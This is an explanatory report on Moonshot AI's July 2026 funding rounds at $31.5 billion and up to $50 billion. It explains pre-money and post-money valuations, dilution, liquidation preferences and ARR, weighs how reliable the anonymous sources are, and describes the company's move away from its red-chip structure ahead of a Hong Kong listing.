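# Moonshot AI's two funding rounds of July 2026: $31.5 billion, then up to $50 billion

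## Moonshot AI and how a funding round sets a valuation

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops the Kimi family of AI models. On 21 July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company was about to finish a funding round at a valuation of $31.5 billion and would open another in August at up to $50 billion, its last before a planned Hong Kong listing. Quartz (2026) summarized the report the same day, and Dina (2026) covered it on 22 July in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*. The first round closed about a week later and raised $3.5 billion, taking the valuation to $35 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The second ran until early October, when Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) put the valuation at $50 billion.

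Almost none of these figures came from Moonshot. Most came from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and only some include the new money.

### The company

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot with three fellow alumni of Tsinghua University: Zhang Yutao, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin. The Chinese financial site JRJ (金融界) dates the founding to 17 April 2023 in *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调，大模型的“稀缺性溢价”还能撑多久？* (2026). Yang had earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in four years and worked at Google and Meta. XLNet, a paper he led on training language models, has more than 10,000 citations (The Wire China, 2025). The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album.

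Moonshot released Kimi, a chatbot and its underlying language model, in October 2023 and gave it the name Yang uses in English. The company at first kept its models closed. After DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, rose to prominence in early 2025 with cheaply trained open models, Moonshot began releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The latest, Kimi K3, appeared on 16 July 2026, five days before the funding news. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described it as a possible rival to the best American systems.

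Moonshot can still charge for use of the parameters it gives away, because few customers own the hardware to run a model of that size. Developers instead send requests to Moonshot's servers through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the token, a unit of text a few characters long. *Moonshot AI’s Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion* (Lv, 2026) reported that K3's standard price is $3 per million tokens sent in and $15 per million generated. Consumers can also buy subscriptions to the Kimi assistant.

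API sales are Moonshot's largest source of revenue, according to Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business (林, 2026, *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑*). *月之暗面：B端收入七成来自API调用，已形成可持续的正向循环* (IT之家, 2026) gives Huang's figure as 70 percent of revenue from business customers. A summary in *月之暗面发布Kimi K3开源模型，API涨价3倍，会员体系调整引争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) puts API and enterprise income at over 70 percent but doesn't say of what, so neither figure establishes the API share of total revenue. The Wire China found that Moonshot had published no financial results as of September 2025.

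### How a round sets a price

Shares in a private company do not trade on an exchange, so they have no market price. When the company wants to raise money, it negotiates with a small group of investors, often led by one of them, over what the business is worth before the investment. The agreed figure is the pre-money valuation. Dividing it by the number of existing shares gives the price at which the company issues new shares to the investors. The company receives the cash, and the pre-money valuation plus that cash is the post-money valuation.

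Suppose a company has 90 million shares and agrees with investors on a pre-money valuation of $900 million, so each share costs $10. The investors put in $100 million and receive 10 million new shares. The company now has 100 million shares and a post-money valuation of $1 billion. The investors own 10 percent of it, which is the $100 million they put in divided by the post-money valuation.

A founder who held 45 million shares owned half the company before the raise and owns 45 percent after it, a reduction called dilution. Her shares are still worth $450 million on paper, at $10 each, because the company now has $100 million more in the bank.

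A year later the same company raises $300 million at a pre-money valuation of $1.5 billion. It has 100 million shares, so the price is $15 per share, and the second group of investors receives 20 million shares.

| | Before any raise | After the $100m raise | After the $300m raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per new share | – | $10 | $15 |
| Shares in existence | 90 million | 100 million | 120 million |
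| Post-money valuation | – | $1.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Founder's 45 million shares | 50% | 45% | 37.5% |
| Earlier investors' 10 million shares | – | 10% | 8.3% |
| Later investors' 20 million shares | – | – | 16.7% |

A person who held one share throughout gained 50 percent, as the price rose from $10 to $15. The post-money valuation rose by 80 percent because it also includes the $300 million that the later investors paid in, so comparing post-money valuations overstates the gain. The step-up excludes that new money by dividing the later round's pre-money valuation by the earlier round's post-money valuation. Here that is $1.5 billion divided by $1.0 billion, or 1.5 times, which matches the rise in the share price. For Moonshot's two rounds, the same calculation is $50 billion divided by $35 billion, or about 1.4 times.

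The match is exact only if the company issues no other shares between the rounds, and companies often issue some to employees. If the invented company had given its staff 5 million shares during the year, the $1.5 billion would have been divided among 105 million shares. The price would have been about $14.29 per share, with the step-up still at 1.5.

The amount raised also affects the post-money valuation. If the investors in the first raise had put in $200 million at the same $900 million pre-money valuation, the post-money valuation would have been $1.1 billion and their stake about 18 percent. The price per share would still have been $10, and nobody would have changed their opinion of the business. Something similar happened in Moonshot's first round, in which the company sought $1 billion to $2 billion and took $3.5 billion. The amount and the price can both change until closing, when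 investors have signed and paid and own the shares, so the figures in reports of a round that is "about to close" may not be final.

### A price for a tenth of the company

In Moonshot's first round, the new investors paid $3.5 billion for about a tenth of the company, giving it a post-money valuation of $35 billion. The whole company would be worth that much if every share were worth what the new investors paid per share, but no one offered to buy the other nine tenths.

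A price reached this way may lean high, because the buyers in a round are the investors most eager to own the shares. Those who think the company is overpriced stay out, whereas on an exchange some of them would be selling. Buyers may also be thinking mainly about the company's next valuation. Huang Lichong, the president of an investment firm, told the newspaper in the article carried by 金融界 that demand in July partly reflected real improvement in the business, but he also saw investors rushing to get in ahead of the listing.

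The second reason is that investors in late private rounds often get contractual rights that founders and employees do not have. The most common is a liquidation preference, which means that if the company is sold or wound up, these investors get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. Suppose that in the invented company the later investors alone, who paid $300 million, have this right, and a buyer acquires the whole company for only $600 million. An even split would pay $5 for each of the 120 million shares. With the preference, the later investors take back their $300 million, or $15 a share, and the holders of the other 100 million shares get $3 a share.

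So the later investors paid $15 for a share plus a form of insurance. Ordinary shares lack the insurance and are worth less, so multiplying $15 by all 120 million shares overstates their combined value. The overstatement grows with the likelihood of a poor outcome. It may be slight for a company that soon lists at a high price, because such rights usually end at listing. Nobody outside the deals can calculate it for Moonshot, since the company has not made the contracts public.

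### Annual recurring revenue

Reports on Moonshot's valuation usually compare it with the company's annual recurring revenue (ARR). A company calculates ARR by scaling up its current recurring sales, typically for one month, to a full year. For example, recurring sales of $25 million in a month would give an ARR of $300 million, the figure TechNode (2026) and others reported for Moonshot in June 2026.

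A fast-growing company's ARR is much higher than the money it has received. TechNode put Moonshot's ARR at $100 million in March, or a little over $8 million a month. If both figures are right, recurring sales for the first half of 2026 probably came to less than $100 million.

Some of Moonshot's revenue is also less secure than the word "recurring" suggests. Subscribers pay for a month or a year in advance, but developers who pay by the token can switch to a competitor's model at any time. 金融界 points out that ARR is neither audited revenue nor profit. In the same article, Huang Lichong advised looking at what Moonshot has left after paying for cloud capacity, the computing that answers customers' requests, and distributors' commissions. Moonshot has not released that figure.

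### How the numbers reach the public

A private company has no general duty to announce what it raised or from whom. Most of what the public learns comes from people who have seen the documents, such as existing shareholders, prospective investors and staff. In May, Bloomberg's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) relied on people familiar with an email that Moonshot had sent its shareholders. Pandaily's *Kimi Raises $500M in Series C, Cash Reserves Exceed RMB 10 Billion* (2026) reported on an internal memo by Yang that disclosed an earlier round, at the turn of the year. Cheng's article on revenue, *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*, drew on what Moonshot had told investors in talks.

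Few of these people are disinterested. Shareholders gain when the next buyer expects to pay more, and a company raising money benefits when hesitant investors hear that others are bidding. Named sources can have interests too. EqualOcean got its ARR figures for March and April from Wang Xinyu, a partner at the investment arm of Meituan, the delivery company that led Moonshot's round in May. He was in a position to know the figures, but his firm stood to gain if they looked good. The leaks probably favour good news, though that doesn't make the figures false. The first round's pre-money valuation and the sum raised, which surfaced a week apart, add up exactly to the reported $35 billion.

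Reports from many outlets can also rest on very few sources. Quartz, Dina and TechNode all repeated the same Bloomberg report of 21 July. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, attributed the plans to media reports. The South China Morning Post had its own source, a single person who put the first round's valuation at $30 billion, not $31.5 billion (Jiang, 2026, *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO*). Moonshot did not respond to Jiang's request for comment, or to Bloomberg's a week later. One of the few statements on the record came from the company's president, Zhang Yutong, who wrote on social media on 18 July that ARR had multiplied since K3's release. She gave no valuation in the account by Red Star Capital, a Chinese business news desk (红星资本局, 2026, *月之暗面已完成IPO前最后一轮融资，正推进明年第一季度赴港上市*).

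Reports give several valuations for the first round. When it opened in June, Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) put the valuation at $30 billion, and TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) specified that this excluded the new money. By late July the pre-money valuation was $31.5 billion and the post-money valuation was $35 billion. The "$45.2 billion" in the ChinaTechNews.com headline is the $35 billion figure in Singapore dollars.

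The letters given to rounds are no more reliable. Companies and reporters label successive rounds A, B, C and so on, but no authority assigns the labels, and when money arrives in quick instalments, people disagree about where one round ends and the next begins. 金融界 labels May the E round and July the F round. 红星资本局 labels May D, June E and July F, apparently counting the first round both when its price emerged and when it closed, and counts six rounds for the year. 虎嗅网 had counted four by 21 July. Both lettered sequences label the round that closed in July F, and TechNode accordingly called the one at $50 billion the G round.

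## The first round: $31.5 billion before the new money

Moonshot began looking for investors for the first round before it had closed its previous one, which was led by Meituan and valued the company at $20 billion including the new money. On 8 June 2026, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot was in early talks to raise more than $1 billion, and as much as $2 billion, at a valuation of $30 billion. The new raise would be its third in six months.

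The same day, Jiang (2026) gave a target of $1 billion to $2 billion in *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China’s AI race intensifies*, but wrote that Moonshot had completed the $20 billion round in May. The two accounts may differ only over what "completed" means, since investors can agree to terms weeks before they pay.

On 30 June, Shanghai Securities News (上海证券报) reported in *月之暗面，估值增至315亿美元* that the $20 billion round had closed in recent days and that Moonshot had opened a new round at a pre-money valuation of $31.5 billion. A later article from the same newspaper, reprinted in 证券时报 as *Pre-IPO融资或提前完成 月之暗面加速冲击上市*, dated the opening of the new round to mid-June. So for part of June, Moonshot was offering shares at the higher valuation while the $20 billion round was still closing.

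### Moonshot's warning to investors

The day before the $31.5 billion valuation became public, Moonshot said in a statement published by the financial site 财经网 that people were using its name to offer false investments and share deals, and that it suspected fraud. Some of these people claimed to have secured a share of the round, or showed papers with a company seal that supposedly guaranteed one.

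Moonshot said it had promised no one an allocation of new shares and confirmed allocations only when the money arrived, so the total was not final until the round closed. Quartz and Dina, summarizing Bloomberg's report of 21 July, gave the price of the round but not the amount raised.

Moonshot also said in the statement that it had not appointed or authorized any outside firm to advise on its financings. That is hard to reconcile with Jiang's June article, which cited a firm called HF Capital as the deal's financial adviser. HF Capital said Moonshot was aiming for a valuation about 50 percent above the previous round's $20 billion, which comes to $30 billion. The firm later removed details of the deal from a post on the messaging app WeChat. Moonshot's statement did not name HF Capital, and the firm may have been working for a prospective investor, so both accounts could be partly right.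 The $30 billion figure doesn't depend on HF Capital, because Bloomberg got it from its own sources.

### The closing

By 21 July, Bloomberg's sources expected the round to close within days. A day later, Jiang's source said it would close in late July or early August. Two sources reported on 29 July that it had closed.

Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had raised $3.5 billion against a target of $1 billion to $2 billion. ChinaTechNews.com copied the report from The Straits Times in Singapore. OODA Loop's *China's Moonshot AI Passes Funding Goal to Hit $35 Billion Value* reproduces the opening without the amounts in Singapore dollars, and its headline is probably Bloomberg's own.

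The other was STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, which marked its report as an exclusive. 东方财富网's *月之暗面Kimi完成F轮超35亿美元融资* (2026) carried the report at 17:07 Beijing time. The report put the raise at "over" $3.5 billion and the post-money valuation at $35 billion. It also said that Moonshot had closed the round early because the money exceeded the target "more than three times", and that the second round, due to start in August, had already begun.

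It is unclear how early the round closed. Moonshot had never announced a deadline, and 29 July falls within the period Jiang's source had given a week earlier. The company may have privately planned a later date, but the only change visible from outside was that the second round started in late July instead of August.

Moonshot had a reason to stop taking money in the first round. The second round's price per share was to be about 1.4 times the first round's, so each further $1 billion accepted in the first round would require issuing over 40 percent more shares than $1 billion raised in the second. The company had already accepted at the lower price at least $1.5 billion more than it originally sought.

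### $30 billion, $31.5 billion and $35 billion

Two of the three reported valuations describe the same deal. It valued Moonshot at $31.5 billion before the new investors put in $3.5 billion and at $35 billion afterward, giving them a 10 percent stake.

The table compares that outcome with what Moonshot's original target would have produced at the same price:

| New money | Post-money valuation | New investors' stake | What remains of an earlier 10 percent stake |
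|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $32.5 billion | 3.1% | 9.7% |
| $2 billion | $33.5 billion | 6.0% | 9.4% |
| $3.5 billion | $35 billion | 10.0% | 9.0% |

The Chinese reports say the round raised "over" $3.5 billion, but a slightly larger amount would change little. If it raised $3.6 billion, for example, the post-money valuation would be $35.1 billion and the stake 10.3 percent.

It is unclear how the $30 billion figure relates to the $31.5 billion one. TechNode described $30 billion in June as a pre-money valuation, so it may have been an opening position that Moonshot raised by 5 percent before the end of the month. It may also have been $31.5 billion rounded down, which would explain why $30 billion was still in use after the exact figure was public. Stanciuc (2026) wrote "over $30 billion" in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* on 19 July, and Jiang's source was still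 using $30 billion on 22 July.

The later figure of $31.5 billion excluded the new money, according to Shanghai Securities News and, after the closing, KrASIA, a business news site. Adding $1.5 billion, the middle of the target range, to a pre-money valuation of $30 billion gives the same total, so the figure could have been the expected post-money valuation. But from $30 billion, Moonshot would have needed to raise $5 billion to reach $35 billion, and reports of the closing put the raise at $3.5 billion or slightly more.

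Although the three figures match, the $35 billion may not independently confirm the other two, because whoever gave it to reporters may have calculated it by adding them together.

### Did the round exceed its target three times over?

Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion, so the $3.5 billion it raised was between 1.75 and 3.5 times its target. TechNode (2026) used the upper end of the range and called the raise roughly twice the target. "More than three times" is correct only if the target was below about $1.17 billion. That is possible, because Bloomberg had reported in June that the early talks were about raising "more than $1 billion".

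The Chinese wording allows a stricter reading, in which the excess alone was more than three times the target. The total would then be more than four times the target, so the target would be less than $875 million. No published figure is that low.

BlockBeats' *Kimi completes over $3.5 billion in financing* (2026) instead reports that investors applied to put in more than three times the target, and that Moonshot could have accepted less than they offered. This explanation would fit any target in the range. If Moonshot wanted $1.5 billion, investors might have offered $5 billion and the company might have taken $3.5 billion.

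However, BlockBeats cited STAR Market Daily, and that newspaper's text, as carried by 东方财富网, does not mention applications. Li Yutong of National Business Daily, another Chinese newspaper, first repeated the "more than three times" claim on 29 July, in 李 (2026), *月之暗面Kimi完成35亿美元F轮融资 Pre IPO轮已提前开启*. In a longer article the next day, Li wrote that the amount *actually raised* was more than three times over the target, which suggests that the figure does not refer to applications.

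*月之暗面完成超35亿美元融资* (2026), from Economic Information Daily (经济参考报), said only that the money exceeded the target "several times", as did Shanghai Securities News. The safest statement is that Moonshot raised at least 1.75 times its target. The claim of more than three times is true only if the target was close to $1 billion or the figure counts money that Moonshot turned away.

### What Kimi K3 can explain

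Many accounts of the closing credited Kimi K3. Bloomberg wrote that Moonshot was benefiting from the model's momentum, and Lv attributed investors' enthusiasm largely to Silicon Valley's interest in K3. Wallstreetcn's *Excess Financing of $3.5 Billion* (2026) said the model directly triggered the rush to invest.

K3's success cannot explain the price, because Shanghai Securities News published the $31.5 billion figure on 30 June and K3 appeared on 16 July. Five days after the launch, Bloomberg's sources were still giving $31.5 billion, and the closing figures imply the same pre-money valuation. Investors may have heard in June that a strong model was coming and paid partly for that expectation, but that isn't in any of these reports.

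K3 could still have affected how much money came in. Moonshot had set its price weeks earlier and didn't change it, so after the launch investors could buy into what looked like a better company at the old price. The extra demand would then have increased the size of the round. It could also have made the round close earlier, because Moonshot would have reached the amount it was willing to accept sooner.

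The reason Moonshot did not raise the price mid-round is unknown. If some investors had already paid, raising it would have meant selling shares in the same round at two prices. Opening a separate round at $50 billion avoided that.

Even the effect on size is an inference, because the reports give no running total from before 16 July. The round may already have passed $2 billion by then. Moonshot's statement of 29 June suggests that demand was strong before K3, because people would have little reason to forge a guaranteed place in a round that anyone could join. By 30 July, someone close to the company had told Shanghai Securities News that too many institutions wanted to invest and that Moonshot had tightened its entry requirements. The second round was open by then, so the comment may not describe the first.

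### Who confirmed the closing

Moonshot may have confirmed the figures to one news outlet, The Paper (澎湃新闻) in Shanghai, but two copies of its article differ on this. In the copy on the financial portal 东方财富网, *月之暗面完成超35亿美元F轮融资* (2026), the reporter had confirmed with Moonshot that the round had closed with over $3.5 billion raised and a valuation of $35 billion. In the copy on Wallstreetcn, the reporter had only "learned" this. The two texts are otherwise almost the same.

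The copy with the confirmation is timed 18:49 on 29 July, and the one without it 19:51. The Paper may have withdrawn the claim that Moonshot had confirmed the news, but the times don't prove it, because sites that republish articles don't always do so in order.

Other reporters, including Bloomberg's, got no answer from the company. 李 asked on 29 July and again for the next day's article, and received no response either time. Lv had not heard back by 30 July. Given these unanswered requests, one sentence that appears in only one of two copies is weak evidence of an official confirmation.

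Several news outlets cited unnamed sources for the closing. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter, National Business Daily cited a person close to the company, and Shanghai Securities News wrote that unnamed people had confirmed the news. Wallstreetcn quoted a person close to Moonshot who said only that the figures matched what they had heard, so that person may have been repeating the same rumor.

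There are fewer independent sources than Chinese articles. STAR Market Daily, National Business Daily and The Paper describe the target, the early close and the start of the second round in nearly identical sentences, so their reporters were probably working from the same message. In Hong Kong, The Standard's *Moonshot AI hit US35 bln valuation after fundraising blew past expectations* took its figures from Bloomberg, as did TechNode.

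That leaves perhaps two main accounts, Bloomberg's and the one behind the Chinese reports. They agree on the valuation and, allowing for rounding, on the amount. Only Bloomberg's gives a target in dollars, and only the Chinese one says Moonshot closed the round early.

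## The second round: $50 billion before a Hong Kong listing

Bloomberg reported on 21 July that Moonshot planned to begin talks in August on a second round, at a valuation of as much as $50 billion, and to make it the last before the listing. TechNode described the $50 billion as a pre-money valuation. 张 (2026) gave the same month and figure a day later in *月之暗面计划开启上市前最后一轮融资谈判，目标投前估值500亿美元*, citing people who had spoken to Beijing News.

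Zhang called $50 billion the target, whereas Bloomberg reported it as the upper limit. An upper limit quoted before talks begin commits a company to very little, since a deal at $42 billion would also fall within it.

Benzinga's *China's Moonshot AI Bets on Kimi K3 Momentum, Eyes $50 Billion Valuation* (2026) probably conflates two articles when it gives a further source for the $50 billion price, a deleted WeChat post by HF Capital that it says the South China Morning Post had cited. Jiang credited the $50 billion to Bloomberg on 22 July, and the post that HF Capital edited in June was about the $30 billion valuation.

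The round opened in the last days of July. By 29 July, Moonshot was approaching investors at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, previously given as "as much as" $50 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*. STAR Market Daily attributed the early start to the early close of the first round.

At that point $50 billion was only the asking price. On 5 August, TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report that institutions were registering the sums they intended to invest. This was a sign that investors would pay that price, though they can usually still withdraw after registering.

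The two rounds may have overlapped for a few days. 凤凰网's *月之暗面Kimi启动Pre-IPO融资，估值达500亿美元* (2026) said the first round was fully completed on Sunday, 2 August, four days after other outlets had reported it closed. Perhaps the last payments arrived that weekend. The first round had overlapped with the Meituan-led round in the same way.

### The terms of entry

Two conditions are known, both from one person whom STAR Market Daily described as someone in the business who had long followed Moonshot's deals. Investors had to pay by 15 August, and only institutions managing more than $500 million could be listed directly on the company's shareholder register.

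The same person told the newspaper that places in the round had suddenly become scarce after K3's release. An intermediary would also stress scarcity and a deadline ten days away to a hesitant client, and the newspaper did not disclose whether its source was an intermediary. Another weakness is that the 凤凰网 article that carried these terms attributes 2025 revenue and profit figures to a prospectus, although Moonshot had not published one.

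The threshold applies to the size of the investor, not the size of the investment. An institution that manages $600 million could buy $5 million of shares in its own name, but a family with $200 million could not buy $50 million of shares that way. Moonshot may also have set a minimum investment, but no report mentions one.

A company about to list has practical reasons to keep the number of direct shareholders low. Each one may have to sign the round's contracts and consent to later changes, and the company has to show the exchange who owns it. Chinese law also caps a limited liability company at 50 shareholders. Moonshot has not given its own reasons.

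Smaller investors usually get around such a rule by pooling their money. A manager sets up a special purpose vehicle, a company or partnership that exists to hold one investment, and sells interests in it. If a firm with $2 billion under management buys $60 million of shares this way for thirty clients, the register shows one new shareholder. It is unclear whether Moonshot accepted such vehicles, but a rule about who may enter the register directly suggests that the company expected some investors to come in indirectly.

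The clients then own part of the vehicle and no shares in Moonshot. The manager casts any votes, receives any information Moonshot sends shareholders, and decides when to sell after the listing. Any liquidation preference belongs to the vehicle, so the clients benefit only as far as their contract with the manager allows.

They also pay fees. Suppose a client puts $1 million into a vehicle that charges 2 percent at the start and a fifth of any profit, which are typical rates, not ones reported for Moonshot. The vehicle buys $980,000 of shares. If the share price rises by 30 percent, the shares are worth $1,274,000 and the manager takes $54,800 of the profit. The client gains 21.9 percent, compared with 30 percent for a direct shareholder. If the price falls by 30 percent, the client loses 31.4 percent.

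The client must also trust that the vehicle has the shares. A company registry may list the vehicle, but it does not show whose money the vehicle holds. In June, Moonshot warned of fraud by people who claimed to have places in a round. A threshold that keeps most buyers off the register gives such people more potential customers.

These conditions are milder than those of DeepSeek, which raised $7.4 billion in June at a valuation above $50 billion. Gordon, citing The Information, wrote that DeepSeek's commercial investors accepted no voting rights and a five-year lock-up, during which they may not sell. A state fund got voting rights and no lock-up. No report mentions either restriction for Moonshot's second round. If there were none, an investor who bought into both companies at the same valuation got a more useful share from Moonshot.

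### From "next week" to October

On 29 July, someone at an investment institution told 澎湃新闻 that demand was very strong and the round might close the following week. A week later, the deadline for investors to pay was 15 August. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round*, written by the Chinese site IPO Zaozhidao, then reported that Moonshot had told investors who had confirmed their interest to expect a final closing on 27 August.

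Those three dates may belong to a single timetable. The person quoted in July may have meant that Moonshot would stop taking orders the next week, with payment due by 15 August and the last of the paperwork on 27 August. A round can have several closings, so investors who pay early can get their shares without waiting for everyone else.

It is less clear what happened after 27 August. On 3 September, China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) still described the round as ongoing. That may have been out of date, because the article was summarizing another outlet's story about the listing and mentioned the round only as background.

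Bloomberg reported on 6 October that the round was complete. 凤凰网's *月之暗面完成IPO前融资 估值500亿美元 拟明年第一季度香港上市* (2026) summarized the story in Chinese, and البيان's *50 مليار دولار تقييم «Moonshot AI» الصينية* (2026) ran it in Arabic. Both describe the round as finished at a valuation of about $50 billion, but neither gives a closing date. Sacra's company profile, *Moonshot AI*, dates the closing to October, but that may just be the month of the news. The round could have closed on schedule in August and gone unreported for almost six weeks.

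If the round did run late, the cause is unknown. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, described data security investigations by Chinese agencies involving both Moonshot and DeepSeek as a risk to the listing. The investigations may also have made investors in the round hesitate, but no report links them to a delay.

东方财富网's *月之暗面据悉即将完成IPO前融资 估值将达500亿美元* (2026), a single sentence from STAR Market Daily on 6 October, contradicts the other reports by saying that Moonshot is *about to* complete the round. It gives the same listing date as Bloomberg and appeared half an hour before the Chinese summary, so it is more likely a hurried version of the same news than separate information. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment during China's National Day holiday.

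### How much Moonshot raised

None of these October reports gives the amount raised, and no confirmed figure is known as of early December 2026.

The "nearly $6 billion" in the August article on 凤凰网 is an estimate that assumes Moonshot would follow common practice and sell about 10 percent of the company in the round. Existing shareholders would then keep 90 percent, worth the pre-money valuation of $50 billion. The whole company would be worth $50 billion divided by 0.9, or about $55.6 billion, of which $5.6 billion would be new money.

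Moonshot's earlier rounds support the assumption. The first round sold 10 percent. The round led by Meituan raised over $2 billion at a post-money valuation of $20 billion, according to China Money Network, so it also sold about 10 percent. The round at the turn of the year raised $500 million at a post-money valuation of $4.3 billion, according to 腾讯财经's *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值*, so it sold 11.6 percent.

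The second round could still have been smaller. Moonshot had just received $3.5 billion and was planning to sell several billion dollars of new shares in Hong Kong, so it had less need for cash than before. At a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, the possibilities look like this:

| Share of the company sold | New money | Post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.6 billion | $52.6 billion |
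| 7.5% | $4.1 billion | $54.1 billion |
| 10% | $5.6 billion | $55.6 billion |
| 12% | $6.8 billion | $56.8 billion |

The valuation reported in October does not narrow this down, because it is unclear whether "about $50 billion" includes the new money. البيان wrote that closing the round had lifted the valuation to about $50 billion, which sounds like a post-money figure. But the same article gives the pre-money figure, $31.5 billion, for the first round. If Bloomberg used the same basis for both rounds, the $50 billion also excludes the new money.

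The difference between pre-money and post-money valuation affects the share price. If $50 billion was the post-money valuation and investors bought 10 percent, they paid $5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $45 billion, and each share cost a tenth less than Moonshot had asked in July. The difference is slight when the raise is small. A company that raises $2 billion at $50 billion pre-money is worth $52 billion afterward, and a reporter might well call both figures "about $50 billion".

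The $50 billion is more likely a pre-money valuation. Bloomberg, 张 and KrASIA all described it that way in July and August, and the October reports do not mention a price cut. Moonshot's prospectus should settle the question, since companies listing in Hong Kong have to disclose their earlier funding rounds there.

### Why there were two rounds

Moonshot has not explained why it opened a second round instead of enlarging the first. In March, according to China Daily (2026), it was discussing something closer to an enlargement, raising up to $1 billion more after a round that had already brought in over $700 million. The expanded round would have valued the company at about $18 billion.

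By 21 July, before the first round had closed, Moonshot already planned a second, possibly to raise money from mainland investors who find it difficult to buy shares in an offshore company. Moonshot was due to finish dismantling its offshore holding structure by the end of July, which Dina wrote would clear the path for raising money inside China. A round that began in August could then include those investors. This can only be part of the explanation, because 腾讯财经 lists the state-backed China Mobile among the investors in the May round, so Moonshot had already raised some mainland money.

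腾讯财经 also reported that Yang Zhilin wanted to move quickly because the period of peak investor interest after a breakthrough ends sooner than most people expect. This explains the speed but not why Moonshot chose a separate round, since enlarging the first would have been faster.

The price is probably the main reason, though this is an inference. Suppose that Moonshot wanted the $3.5 billion it raised in the first round and another $5.6 billion, the estimate for the second. It could have taken all $9.1 billion at the first round's price, or taken the second part at $50 billion pre-money. The ownership afterward would differ as follows:

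| | One enlarged round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders from before the first round | 77.7% | 81.0% |
| Investors who put in the first $3.5 billion | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| Investors who put in the next $5.6 billion | 13.7% | 10.0% |

The founders, employees and early investors keep 3.3 percentage points more of the company with two rounds than with one, worth about $1.8 billion at the second round's price. That gain comes from the second group of investors, who get 10 percent instead of 13.7 percent for the same money.

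Repricing the first round would have saved the older shareholders even more, but it would have been riskier. Reports in June had put that round's valuation at $30 billion and then at $31.5 billion. If Moonshot had asked its investors to accept a $50 billion valuation in mid-July, some might have left, and the company would have had to start again with less money in hand. By closing at the agreed price, it secured $3.5 billion that it would have kept even if the second round had failed.

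This required a second set of contracts and checks within weeks of the first, and it raised the price that the listing would have to exceed. In *Moonshot aims for meteoric valuation with a $3 billion Hong Kong IPO*, Warren Yang wrote in September that Moonshot was reportedly seeking a $50 billion valuation in the listing. If that figure excludes the money raised in Hong Kong, and if the second round brought in $5.6 billion, the listing would price each share 10 percent below what the second-round investors had paid. The $50 billion may only be the private valuation repeated in stories about the listing, but anyone who buys so close to a listing runs a real risk of a small margin between their price and the listing price.

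Investors in the second round paid a price 43 percent above the first round's, but they could see how developers received K3 before investing, and they had less time to wait for a listing at which they might eventually sell. Many of them probably could no longer get into the first round.

Investors who had just bought in the first round did best on paper. If Moonshot sold a tenth of the company in the second round, their stake fell from 10 percent to 9 percent, but the new price raised the value of their shares from $3.5 billion to $5 billion. They could not easily sell those shares before the listing, and investors in a later round sometimes negotiate the right to be repaid before earlier ones if the company fails.

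Some of them may have invested because they expected this gain. Anyone who invested after Bloomberg's report of 21 July could have known that Moonshot hoped to sell shares to the next investors at a much higher price. The prospect of the second round may therefore have helped to fill the first, along with enthusiasm for K3.

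## The change of corporate structure and the Hong Kong listing

To list in Hong Kong, Moonshot first had to change which company its shareholders owned. They held shares in a Cayman Islands holding company, while the staff and business were in Beijing. Chinese regulators had begun to object to this arrangement, known as a red-chip structure, and in May 2026 Moonshot told its shareholders it would dismantle its own. It planned to finish by the end of July, but the work was still going on in mid-November.

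### How a dollar fund owned part of a Beijing company

In a red-chip structure, the founders and investors hold shares in a company registered somewhere like the Cayman Islands, and the investors pay in dollars. *回归之路系列（二）* (李, 薛 and colleagues, 2020), written by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes this company as the one that raises money abroad and eventually lists there. It owns a Hong Kong company, which normally owns a subsidiary in mainland China.

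The subsidiary can control the operating company through ownership or contracts, as Huang, Hu and colleagues explain. Companies usually use contracts where Chinese law limits foreign ownership, as it does in parts of the internet industry. Chinese citizens, often the founders, then own the operating company on paper. They sign over their votes to the subsidiary and give it an option to buy their shares, and the operating company pays the subsidiary most of its profit as service fees. Lawyers call a company controlled this way a variable interest entity (VIE). Moonshot's Cayman company held the Beijing business through a VIE arrangement, according to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*.

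A fund that owned 2 percent of the Cayman company therefore had a stake in a company with a contractual claim on the Beijing company's profits, but owned no part of the Beijing company itself. If the people who owned the Beijing company on paper broke the contracts, the fund's claim would depend on whether a Chinese court enforced them.

### What the regulators changed

Chinese companies can also list in Hong Kong directly, with the mainland company itself issuing shares there, called H shares, and no need for an offshore parent. Both routes fall under rules from March 2023 that the legal guide Chambers' *Private Equity 2025* (2025) calls the Trial Measures. According to the text on the website of HKEX, the Hong Kong exchange, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) supervises overseas listings by Chinese businesses, and supervision must take account of both development and security.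 A company has to file its plans with the CSRC and wait for clearance.

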